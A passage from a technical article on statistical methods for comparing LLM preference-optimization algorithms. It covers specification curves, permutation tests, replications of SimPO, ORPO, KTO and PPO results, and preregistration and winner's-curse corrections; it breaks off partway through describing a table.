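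A test therefore has to compare the observed curve with curves from data in which there is no effect but the specifications are still related. Simonsohn and colleagues produced such curves by reassigning the hurricanes' names at random 500 times and running all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. The real data gave 37 significant results. At least that many appeared in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the real data gave no evidence of an effect ($p = 0.85$).

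Simonsohn and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which employers received fictitious résumés, some with distinctively Black names. All 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for those names, yet the test on the direction of the results gave only $p = 0.125$, because all 90 also agreed in direction in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets, and such ties count as half. The other two statistics gave stronger evidence, both with $p < 0.002$. The median estimate was 3.1 percentage points fewer callbacks, and 85 of the 90 results were significant.

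For two alignment methods that answered the same prompts, the equivalent of shuffling names is swapping the methods' labels. Let $d_{xc}$ be A's score minus B's on prompt $x$ under specification $c$. Swapping the labels on a prompt reverses the sign of $d_{xc}$, and the swap must apply to every specification at once:

$$G_s(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x=1}^{n} s_x\, d_{xc}, \qquad s_x \in \{-1, +1\}$$

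The sign $s_x$ has no subscript $c$, and this is what keeps the specifications as closely related as they were in the real data. The steps are:

1. Calculate the gain under every specification and record three statistics: the median gain, the share of gains with the majority sign, and the share that have that sign and are also significant.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, swap the two methods' labels on that prompt in all specifications.
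3. Recalculate every gain, every significance test and the three statistics.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. For each statistic, the p-value is the share of curves at least as extreme as the real one, counting the real one among them.

If the specifications include several temperatures, each swap exchanges the two methods' answers to a prompt at every temperature. A length-controlled win rate comes from a regression, not a simple average over prompts, so the evaluator has to swap the answers' lengths and verdicts and refit the regression after each round of swaps. The test reuses existing answers and verdicts, but it requires scores for every prompt, so nobody can run it on published averages such as the 20 SimPO gains.

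*Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) applies the same technique to a different family of statistical models, using the same sign flips in every specification to preserve the dependence between specifications. It also states that a significant joint result means the effect is nonzero in at least one specification, so a significant curve does not show that method A leads under all of them.

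The published 2020 method uses slightly different statistics. It keeps the median and the share of significant results, but replaces the share of results with the majority sign with a combined z-value, which adds up the strength of evidence from all specifications. For data without random assignment, it resamples instead of shuffling. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, documentation for the R package specr, explains that the software subtracts the estimated effect from the data for each specification, so that the true effect becomes zero, and then draws the same random rows for every specification. An early version of specr refitted each specification on too many rows, which made the p-values too small, and the developers ask anyone who used it to recompute their results.

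A joint test can correct some faults in the individual tests. In a simulation by Simonsohn and colleagues, five regressions whose assumptions did not fit the data each produced false positives more than 40% of the time. The joint tests produced them about 5% of the time, the intended rate. But shuffling the labels can't correct a biased measurement. If a judge rewards phrases that one method has learned to use, the test will correctly reject chance as the explanation for the difference in scores, but the gain will still be false.

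### A worked example with invented data

The numbers in this example are invented. Two methods, A and B, answer six prompts, and judges rate each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows A's rating minus B's under three specifications. The last column gives the p-value from a label-swapping test of each specification alone.

| Specification | Prompt 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Gain | p-value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
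| Judge 1, greedy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| Judge 1, temperature 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Judge 2, greedy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

A researcher who ran only the first specification could report a significant gain of 2.5 points. Method A also leads under the other two, which seems to confirm the gain.

With six prompts, there are only $2^6 = 64$ ways to assign the labels, so all of them can be checked. For example, swapping the labels on prompts 5 and 6 changes the three gains to 1.5, 1.2 and 1.5. With so few prompts, a single specification is significant at the 5% level only if one method beats the other on all six.

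| Statistic | Real data | Label assignments at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gain | 1.5 | 6 of 64 | 0.09 |
| Share with the majority sign | 3 of 3 | 38 of 64 | 0.59 |
| Share significant | 1 of 3 | 6 of 64 | 0.09 |

The three specifications agree in direction in 59% of the assignments, but would agree in only 25% if they were independent. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence for method A. None of the three joint tests is significant, even though one specification was significant alone.

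Counting ties as half, as Simonsohn and colleagues do, would lower the last p-value to 0.047. With hundreds of prompts, the two rules usually give nearly the same p-value, but researchers should still choose between them, and choose which of the three statistics is the main one, before seeing the data.

### Two checkpoints or two methods

When each method has only one training run, the label-swapping test checks whether two checkpoints' answers to the prompts are interchangeable. Two DPO checkpoints trained with different seeds might also fail this test, because one can be better than the other. Adding specifications or prompts makes the test more sensitive to such a difference but does not show whether the method or the seed caused it.

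A permutation test of the methods has to swap method labels between whole training runs. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/20 = 0.10$. Four runs per method give 70 ways and a smallest p-value of 0.03. An exact test at the 5% level therefore requires at least four runs per method. A t-test can reach significance with fewer, but it assumes that scores from different runs follow a normal distribution.

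The twelve positive gains in the SimPO curve come from only four pairs of trained models. If the labels could be swapped only for a whole pair, there would be 16 possible assignments, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.125 even if SimPO won in every pair. Using four starting models makes the result more general than using one would, but the curve contains far less independent evidence than twelve separate pairs would provide.

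### Objections and replies

Critics object that a specification curve gives good and bad specifications equal weight. Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being*, simulated a treatment with no effect and a background variable that did affect the outcome. Of the two specifications, the one that adjusted for the background variable gave an estimated effect near 0, and the one that did not gave an estimate near 1. The median estimate was about 0.5, and the joint test indicated an effect in every simulation.

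Simonsohn and colleagues would reply that a specification known to be biased should never have been on the list. That is right in principle, but it makes the result depend entirely on the rules for admitting specifications. Semken and Rossell propose weighting each specification by how well the data support it. This works for regression models, but there is no comparable calculation for determining which judge is right. If human labels exist, an evaluator could weight judges by how well they agree with those labels. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* points out that when many analysts study the same data, their results form a multiverse weighted by how often analysts make each choice. Popularity is a poor guide for benchmarks, though, because many papers copy settings from one another.

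Weighting every specification equally can unintentionally give more weight to judges with more templates. Suppose judge 1 has four templates that each give a gain of 4 points, and judge 2 has one template that gives no gain. The median of the five specifications is 4, but averaging within each judge first and then across judges gives 2. Using the same number of templates for every judge avoids this problem.

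Another objection is that the set of specifications is itself arbitrary, so researchers are free to choose the list instead of the result. Simonsohn and colleagues concede that experts will draw up different lists and that nobody can think of every valid option. They reply that a whole family of specifications is harder to select for its result than a single one, and that the curve helps to show where a disagreement lies. Critics of the hurricane study had argued about which storms and controls were valid. The curve showed that the finding was fragile even among specifications the original team should have accepted, so readers did not have to settle that argument. This defence seems good only when researchers freeze the list in advance.

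The objection to the median is harder to answer. An influential 2019 study of teenagers summarized its specification curves by the median and concluded that technology was about as weakly related to well-being as eating potatoes. Semken and Rossell found that the relationship differed by device, by gender, and by whether parents or teenagers assessed well-being. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) adds that the relationship was close to zero for television but large for mobile phones, so the median described neither device.

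A median would also hide the reversal between CPO and DPO on Mistral-Instruct. CPO beats DPO by 3.9 points on the raw win rate but trails it by 3.0 with length control. The median difference is 0.45 points, which suggests that the choice of method hardly matters.

One reply is to draw a separate curve for each question, and specr can compute the joint statistics separately for groups of specifications. Another is to use the median only as a test statistic, not as an estimate of how much better a method is. Rognon-Vael and Rossell prefer to test each specification separately and control the share of discoveries that are false. They studied e-values, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. Researchers can average e-values across related hypotheses, but a standard p-value correction that allows for related tests was usually slightly more powerful for controlling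 false discoveries.

The developers of specr doubt that the joint test is often appropriate, because researchers can rarely be sure that their options are equivalent. They added it only after frequent requests. For alignment comparisons, the plot is probably more useful than the test. It doesn't require assuming that every specification deserves equal weight, and it shows which choice to investigate when the gain disappears. The test is worth adding when the specifications all address one question and the evaluator has saved scores for every prompt.

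## Replications of preference-optimization results

The specifications in a multiverse analysis usually all use one team's training runs, data and software, so an error in any of these can affect the whole curve. Replication by other researchers is a stronger check. Several teams have retested preference methods that reportedly beat DPO. The gains mostly shrank, but some of the retests have faults as serious as those in the original papers.

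### Three ways to test a result again

The easiest way to replicate a preference-optimization result is to re-evaluate the original team's released models. Qu and colleagues, for example, judged the SimPO team's models with GPT-4.1 and found that SimPO no longer led on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. This kind of retest checks the evaluation but not the training, so it can't show whether a new SimPO run would produce an equally good model.

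Retraining by the original recipe tests whether a result is repeatable. Cho and colleagues came close to this when they trained Mistral-Instruct with SimPO using three new seeds. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 31.4%, compared with the 32.1% that Meng and colleagues had published, so SimPO's score seems repeatable for this starting model. The experiment covered only SimPO and Cho and colleagues' own method, so it does not test SimPO's gain over DPO.

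The third way, used in all the largest retests, is to train every method again in one shared pipeline, often with newer models or different data. This tests whether a claim holds more generally, but if a method does badly, the cause may be the new model, the new data or unsuitable settings.

### Eight methods in one pipeline

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight preference methods on Llama 3 and Mistral base models. They applied SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback, the same datasets the SimPO team used for its base models. For most methods they searched at least six values of $\beta$ and three or four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

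ORPO and ASFT did not fit this pipeline in their original form. Both combine SFT and preference learning in a single stage by adding an SFT term to the loss, and neither has a $\beta$. The researchers moved SFT into its own stage, dropped the SFT term and added a $\beta$ that scales the preference score. In a preliminary experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback for both stages, ORPO matched DPO after only the first two changes.

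| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO after SFT, with the SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO after SFT, without the SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO after SFT | 23.4 | 17.5 |

In the main experiment, tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points to ORPO's length-controlled win rate. This result helps show how good the underlying loss is, though ORPO's users could object that the revised version is a different method, because training in one stage was much of its appeal. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from an SFT model and kept the SFT term, which is the weakest of the three versions here, so their tables may understate what the loss can do.

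These are the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column averages over each method's three best settings. The MT-Bench judge was Kimi K2.5, a newer model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, best setting | Mean of three best settings | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
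| DPO | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| NCA | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| APO-Zero | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| ASFT | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

In this experiment, SimPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard. The SimPO paper reported gains of 3.8 and 7.5 for Llama-3-Base, its closest matching setup. Each length-controlled score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the experiment is too imprecise to rank the top four methods on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO had the highest score at its best setting but the lowest of the four when averaged over three settings, which suggests that one lucky or unusually good configuration put it first. On Llama 3.2 3B, all eight methods scored between 10.3 and 11.4, and SimPO was 0.9 points behind DPO.

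### Wider searches for the older methods

Tuning may explain part of the change. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral, and IPO's best value was 0.001 for both models. The SimPO paper, which gives the same IPO formula, included no values below 0.01 in its search for either method. In that paper, IPO trailed DPO by 3.8 points for Llama-3-Base, but here it leads by 1.4 points.

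Both DPO and SimPO scored higher than in the SimPO paper, DPO by 8.6 points and SimPO by 5.7. A poorly tuned DPO baseline in the SimPO paper would explain DPO's larger gain. However, the two teams used different versions of Llama 3, so the search may not account for the whole change.

The hyperparameter search in the new comparison was also unequal, this time in DPO's favour. At 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 18 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for DPO, but only seven values of $\beta$ for SimPO, with a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$. They chose the best settings using AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks they reported. The experiment could therefore understate a real SimPO advantage of a few points. On Mistral, where the search for SimPO was much fuller, SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score of the eight methods, and IPO had the highest length-controlled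 win rate.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest difference was between two types of loss. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores that a method assigns to the winning and losing answers, the two types are

$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = \phi(r_w - r_l), \qquad \ell_{\text{point}} = \psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$$

A pairwise loss, as in DPO, IPO, SimPO and the revised ORPO, depends only on the difference between the scores of the winning and losing answers. A pointwise loss rewards a high score for the winning answer and a low score for the losing answer separately, as in ASFT, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero.

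At 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and both AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the probability of ranking every pairwise method above every pointwise one by chance is 1 in 70 ($p = 0.014$). The four measures are not independent, because they share the same trained models. The comparison of ORPO with ASFT is the most direct evidence, because their revised forms use the same score and differ only in how they combine it. ORPO is 7.4 points ahead on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

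Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the difference by what happens when training raises both scores by the same amount. The difference $r_w - r_l$ stays the same, so a pairwise loss does not change. ASFT's loss, with $\beta = 1$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\varepsilon} = \sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) - 1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount added to both scores. This is zero only in special cases, so ASFT also trains the model to adjust the overall level of its scores for each prompt. That level has no bearing on which answer is better, and the researchers argue that adjusting it uses up capacity the model could spend on difficult pairs.

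They tested the idea by training tiny networks with one to eight hidden units on artificial data. When the data contained differences in level between prompts, the gap between the two types of loss was clear at three hidden units and disappeared above four. This supports the mechanism in principle, but results from a network with three hidden units are weak evidence about language models.

The same explanation is meant to cover the 3B results, where the average gap on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.5 points, compared with 5.1 at 8B. Gaps also shrink when win rates are low, but the same odds ratio as at 8B would still give a gap of about 2.9 points at 3B.

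The mathematics results are useful because a program checked the answers rather than a judge. With Qwen2.5-14B, the four original pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% across six benchmarks, while the four pointwise methods averaged 30.8% to 31.0%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups' scores overlapped. Despite an extensive search, SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points at both sizes, so its small lead in chat does not extend to mathematics.

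The advantage of pairwise losses also depends on the SFT stage. When SFT used only 3% of UltraChat, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

### Twenty methods with five seeds each

Li (2026) went further in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, concluding that the choice of preference loss hardly matters. Li wrote a framework, OXRL, in which the methods differ only where their algorithms require it. In the largest experiment, Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, and Li measured accuracy on 1,319 other GSM8K problems.

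DPO averaged 49.8%, while ORPO had the highest average at 53.9% and SimPO the lowest at 38.2%. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, a result needed a p-value below 0.0026 to be significant. ORPO's was 0.013, so no method was significantly better than DPO, though SimPO was significantly worse. Li put the effect of the loss at about one point and advised practitioners to use plain DPO.

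Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect gains of one point or more, but the experiment was far too small for that. DPO's standard deviation between runs was 2.3 points. If the other method varies equally, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 1.4 points. A t-test at the 5% level then has 80% power only if the real gain is at least about 4.6 points, or nearly 8 with the Bonferroni correction. A real gain of one point would pass the corrected test about 1% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 150 runs per method.

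ORPO's gain over DPO is 4.1 points, with an uncorrected 95% interval from about 1.3 to 6.9. That interval is too narrow because this was the best of 19 comparisons. Still, the data are compatible with a gain several times larger than Li's one point. This evidence does not justify claiming that ORPO is better, but it also does not show that the methods are equal.

### SimPO with an unusual setting

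SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is too large to be noise between runs, but the hyperparameter settings may have caused it. Li ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, although the SimPO team recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. Li says that each variant used its published defaults, but this $\beta$ did not.

The effect on the loss is large. Let $\Delta$ be the winning answer's average log-probability per token minus the losing answer's. SimPO reaches its target margin when $\beta\Delta = \gamma$, so the target for $\Delta$ is $\gamma/\beta$. With Li's values, the target is 5, so the average token in the winning answer must be about 148 times as probable as in the losing one. With the SimPO team's values for Llama-3-Base ($\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$), the target is 0.5, or about 1.6 times as probable.

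SimPO's gradient gives each pair a weight of

$$s = \sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

| Difference $\Delta$ | Weight with $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ | Weight with $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

With $\beta$ in the recommended range, SimPO concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks badly. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives almost equal weight to pairs the model has already learned. In the mathematics experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best $\beta$ for SimPO on Qwen2.5-7B was 20, the highest they tried and 200 times Li's value. Their data and starting model differed from Li's, but the gap is wide enough that Li's result should count as a test of only one SimPO setting.

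### Seeds that changed nothing

After running most of the experiments, Li discovered that changing the seed had no effect on many of them. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which orders the training data, uses seed 0 unless given another, and OXRL did not set one. Training also began from existing weights, so there was no random initialization to vary. At 1.5B, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

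Li fixed and reported the fault, then retrained five methods at 1.5B parameters with three working seeds. The methods ranked in the same order, but their scores changed. The original single run had put SimPO at 43.4%, almost five points above its new average of 38.7%. DPO fell from 51.2% to an average of 49.1%.

The fault may also have affected the 20-method experiment. For 12 of the methods, the final training loss was identical for all five seeds, yet the paper lists a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points in accuracy for every method. Identical weights with greedy decoding should give nearly identical scores. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear how many of the 100 runs were independent.

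### From worst to best

Li reports that SimPO ranks last of five methods at 1.5B parameters and first at 7B. The ranking at 7B depends on how the evaluation software extracts the answer from the model's text. Strict extraction requires a set format, while lenient extraction accepts a number in other formats. These rankings come from the original runs, before the seed fix.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, lenient | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
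|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With lenient extraction, SimPO is fourth of five at 7B, four points behind DPO. It still catches up with SFT, so model size may matter, but "worst to best" is true only with strict extraction. Li notes the role of formatting and suggests that SimPO teaches larger models to format their answers well. That is a different skill from mathematics, though it could be useful to someone whose software reads the answers.

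Even SimPO's strict lead of 2.0 points over DPO is uncertain. Each score rests on a single effective run, since Li did not repeat the 7B training after fixing the seeds. Variation between questions alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 1.4 points. Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights, but used full training for the smaller models. LoRA and full training gave similar scores at 3B, but Li lacked the resources to check this at 7B.

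The extraction rule matters even more at 3B. Before training, the model scored 10.7% with strict extraction and 62.9% with lenient extraction, a difference of 52 points. After SFT on GSM8K, it scored 18.0% and 44.3%, so training raised the strict score by 7 points and lowered the lenient score by 19. DPO also raised the strict score and lowered the lenient one.

Li also reports that on MATH, a harder benchmark with 5,000 problems, the methods scored within 0.54 points of each other and SimPO rose from last to second. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new order could easily be due to chance. The small spread is more informative because it suggests that training on GSM8K problems did little to separate the methods on harder mathematics.

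### Equal searches and an inaccurate judge

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,500 training runs with Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They report 17 algorithms in the abstract but list 18 in the results. They tested the algorithms on summarizing Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness. The hyperparameter search was more even across algorithms than in most comparisons. Each algorithm had three hyperparameters with three values each, for 27 combinations, and the researchers chose the values after consulting the methods' developers.

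They selected runs by reward and by overlap with reference summaries, then had a larger Gemma model compare the selected runs with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler RL method than PPO. The paper describes IPO as consistently top-performing, but on dialogue the IPO model won only about half of its comparisons with the SFT model.

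The researchers estimate that their judge is 70% accurate. If it errs equally often in both directions, a true win rate of $w$ appears as $0.3 + 0.4w$, so a real difference of 10 points between two algorithms appears as 4. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 69% has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the two algorithms' results are independent, the smallest measured difference the test can reliably detect is about 13 points, which corresponds to a real difference of 32. The test can show that DPO beats the SFT model but not which of the leading algorithms is best.

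The formula also gives a maximum measured win rate of 70%, reached when an algorithm wins on every prompt. GRPO's 75% on summaries is about 1.5 standard errors above this maximum, so sampling error could explain the difference. The judge may also be more accurate on these answers than on the data used to test it, or its errors may tend to favour trained models.

Two details limit what the study can show about the usual versions of these methods. Its DPO is an online version that collects new preferences during training, so it has more information than standard DPO. Many of the algorithms, including DPO, also did best at or near the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower rate might have worked better.

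### Mixed results for KTO

KTO learns from unpaired good and bad answers, so it would be useful even if it only matched DPO. Spangher and colleagues found it 10 to 12 points behind their online DPO. Meng and colleagues found it 2.0 to 7.2 points behind DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for all four starting models. They trained every method with the Adam optimizer, although KTO's developers had used RMSProp. They mention this difference but do not say how much it affects the score.

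Li fixed the seeds, ran each method three times, and found KTO 2.1 points ahead of DPO on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points for KTO. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) report the opposite order for models trained on step-by-step solutions, with DPO ahead of both KTO and ORPO. These results are too mixed to rank KTO against DPO in general.

### DPO against PPO

Before the many DPO variants appeared, the main dispute was whether DPO could replace PPO-based RL. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 with each method on five preference datasets. They gave both methods the same labelled pairs and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

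PPO's average score was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (mean 0.7). PPO led by 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The safety gain came entirely from one dataset of Chatbot Arena conversations, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four, PPO's average safety score was slightly lower than DPO's.

The choice of data had a much larger effect. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, so a team that compared PPO on one dataset with DPO on another could easily have reported a gain or loss several times larger than the real difference between the methods.

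Spangher and colleagues found the opposite order a year later, with online DPO about 10 points ahead of PPO. The two results need not conflict. Ivison and colleagues used standard DPO, which learns only from existing answers, while PPO also trained on new ones. Online DPO trains on new answers too, so PPO lacked that advantage in the later study, which also used a much smaller model.

### Choosing pairs for online DPO

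Researchers have also retested claims about which data to train on. One claim is that online DPO learns faster if it requests labels only for the most informative pairs of answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared such a selection method with random selection under the same labelling budget and found no consistent gain in win rate. Selecting informative pairs made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

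The choice of judge affected the conclusion. When a small reward model, DeBERTa, supplied both the labels and the win rates, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points on standard benchmarks. With GPT-5 mini as the judge on the harmlessness task, random selection gave higher win rates, but active selection preserved more of the models' other abilities. For Gemma 2B, active selection also prevented some severe failures that occurred with random selection. Average win rates alone would not have shown this benefit.

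### SimPO and human voters

The best evidence for SimPO outside benchmarks judged by models comes from Chatbot Arena. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned model. In September 2024, the new model ranked 25th on the leaderboard and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original ranked 36th. People cast the votes, so a bias peculiar to GPT-4 Turbo can't explain the improvement.

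The rank is good evidence that the whole recipe works, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss function. The team generated new preference data for this model and used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the winning and losing answers. They report that ArmoRM also significantly improved results in other experiments. The new model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 17% longer than the original's, and people may have preferred longer answers.

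To test the loss, researchers would need to train a DPO model from the same Gemma checkpoint on the same pairs, tune it equally well and enter both models in the Arena. The outcome could be close, because when a model judged the Gemma 2 comparison, SimPO led DPO with length control but trailed it without.

### Claims and results

| Claim | Test | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO beats DPO by several points in chat | Gorbatovski and colleagues retrained both on Llama 3.1 8B | SimPO ahead by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard | SimPO had fewer tuning trials, and the team tuned on a reported benchmark |
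| SimPO produces the best model under 10B | Human votes in Chatbot Arena | First place in September 2024 | Better preference data and longer answers may explain part of it |
| SimPO goes from worst to best as models grow | Li trained five methods at 1.5B and 7B | True with strict answer extraction, but fourth of five at 7B with lenient extraction | Unusual $\beta$, and one effective run per method at 7B |
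| ORPO makes a separate SFT stage unnecessary | Gorbatovski and colleagues trained it with and without one | 8.6 points behind DPO in one stage, 0.7 ahead after SFT without the SFT term | The better version is no longer the original method |
| IPO is weaker than DPO | Three fresh comparisons | Ahead by 1.4 points in chat and 2.6 on GSM8K, but 18 behind on dialogue | The leads are within noise, and the dialogue test used online DPO |
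| KTO matches or beats DPO | Li and Spangher and colleagues | Ahead by 2.1 points on GSM8K, behind by 10 to 12 in the other study | Few seeds in one study, online DPO and a weak judge in the other |
| Pairwise losses beat pointwise ones | Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four of each | A clean split at 8B, little difference at 3B | No other team has confirmed it here, and the gap depends on model size and SFT data |
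| Changing DPO's loss gains almost nothing | Li trained 19 alternatives with five seeds | None significantly better | The test could reliably detect only gains of nearly 8 points |
| PPO beats DPO | Ivison and colleagues used five datasets | PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average | The order reversed in a later study with online DPO and a smaller model |

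## Reporting a comparison and auditing someone else's

Few published gains are independently retested, so most readers have to judge a result from the paper alone. How well they can do this depends on when the authors chose their evaluation protocol and how much they published.

### Fixing the plan first

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a preregistration template for studies that use language models as participants in behavioural experiments. Researchers fill in the exact model versions, full prompts, sampling settings, the judge's version and instructions, and the rule for handling unusable answers. They also list the prompts and models they have already tried, because they may have tested fifteen prompts and registered the one that worked best.

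To show the need for such a plan, Vaccaro used 2,430 specifications to test whether language models are biased towards a number they have just seen. The estimated bias ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Vaccaro considers ordinary machine learning benchmarks less exposed to this problem because their test sets and metrics are fixed. Chat benchmarks seem more exposed than this suggests, because they leave the judge, the decoding settings and much else open.

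For a comparison of SimPO with DPO, the authors could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, one main specification and a list of alternatives, and name the number that will go in the abstract.
2. List everything already tried, including pilot runs.
3. Publish the plan on a registry that records the date.
4. Tune both methods on prompts that are not in the reported benchmark.
5. Train the final models with seeds chosen in advance, and score them on the test prompts once.
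6. Report every specification on the list, and label later additions as exploratory.
7. Release the answers, verdicts, seeds, tuning scores and a record of failed runs.

Parts of this procedure are already in use. After tuning, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) recorded 13 expected outcomes and then scored the test data once. Nine came out as predicted. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists which predictions passed, failed or could not be scored, and sets aside three training seeds for a later replication. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) offers a sensible rule for handling a mistake in a plan: leave the old plan in place, publish a new version and flag the change beside the results.

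The date of a plan is only as reliable as the place that records it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze its plan and published the plan's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. But it concedes that only its private repository records when the plan was frozen.

A public registration date can't prove that nobody ran the experiment first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) solves this by testing models that did not exist yet. The protocol was registered on 25 March 2026, and the main test used the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20. A team with a new preference method could likewise commit to testing it on the next open model of a given size.

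### The winner's curse

Step 4 matters because the best of many candidates has usually been lucky on the items used to choose it, and will score lower on new ones. This effect is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured it for prompts. With 100 candidate prompts and 100 test items, the winner's score was up to 8.8 percentage points too high. The error grew with the number of candidates and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items.

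Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a correction called SIREN. It applies after a search over prompts or other settings has ended:

1. Freeze a shortlist of $K$ candidates from the search.
2. Take a pool of items that the search did not use, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Use the scoring half to give each candidate a weight, with better candidates weighted more.
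4. Average the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

If $S_{rk}$ is candidate $k$'s average score on the scoring half of split $r$, and $T_{rk}$ its average on the held-out half, the estimate from $R$ splits is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{rk}\,T_{rk}, \qquad q_{rk} = \frac{\exp(S_{rk}/\tau)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(S_{r\ell}/\tau)}$$

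A bootstrap over items then gives a confidence interval that accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the held-out scores.

The estimate is the expected score from picking a candidate at random according to these weights, not the score of the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau = 1$, which makes the weights almost equal. With two candidates that score 30% and 40%, the weights are 47.5% and 52.5%, and the estimate is about 35.2%. The better candidate's own score would be 4.8 points higher even if luck played no part.

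Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using random search or DSPy, a software library that searches for better prompts. Combining these with four search budgets gave 176 cases. The "naive" score is the winning prompt's score on the full evaluation pool. The table shows each score's average difference from a reference value, in percentage points, and how often the score correctly showed whether tuning beat the default prompt.

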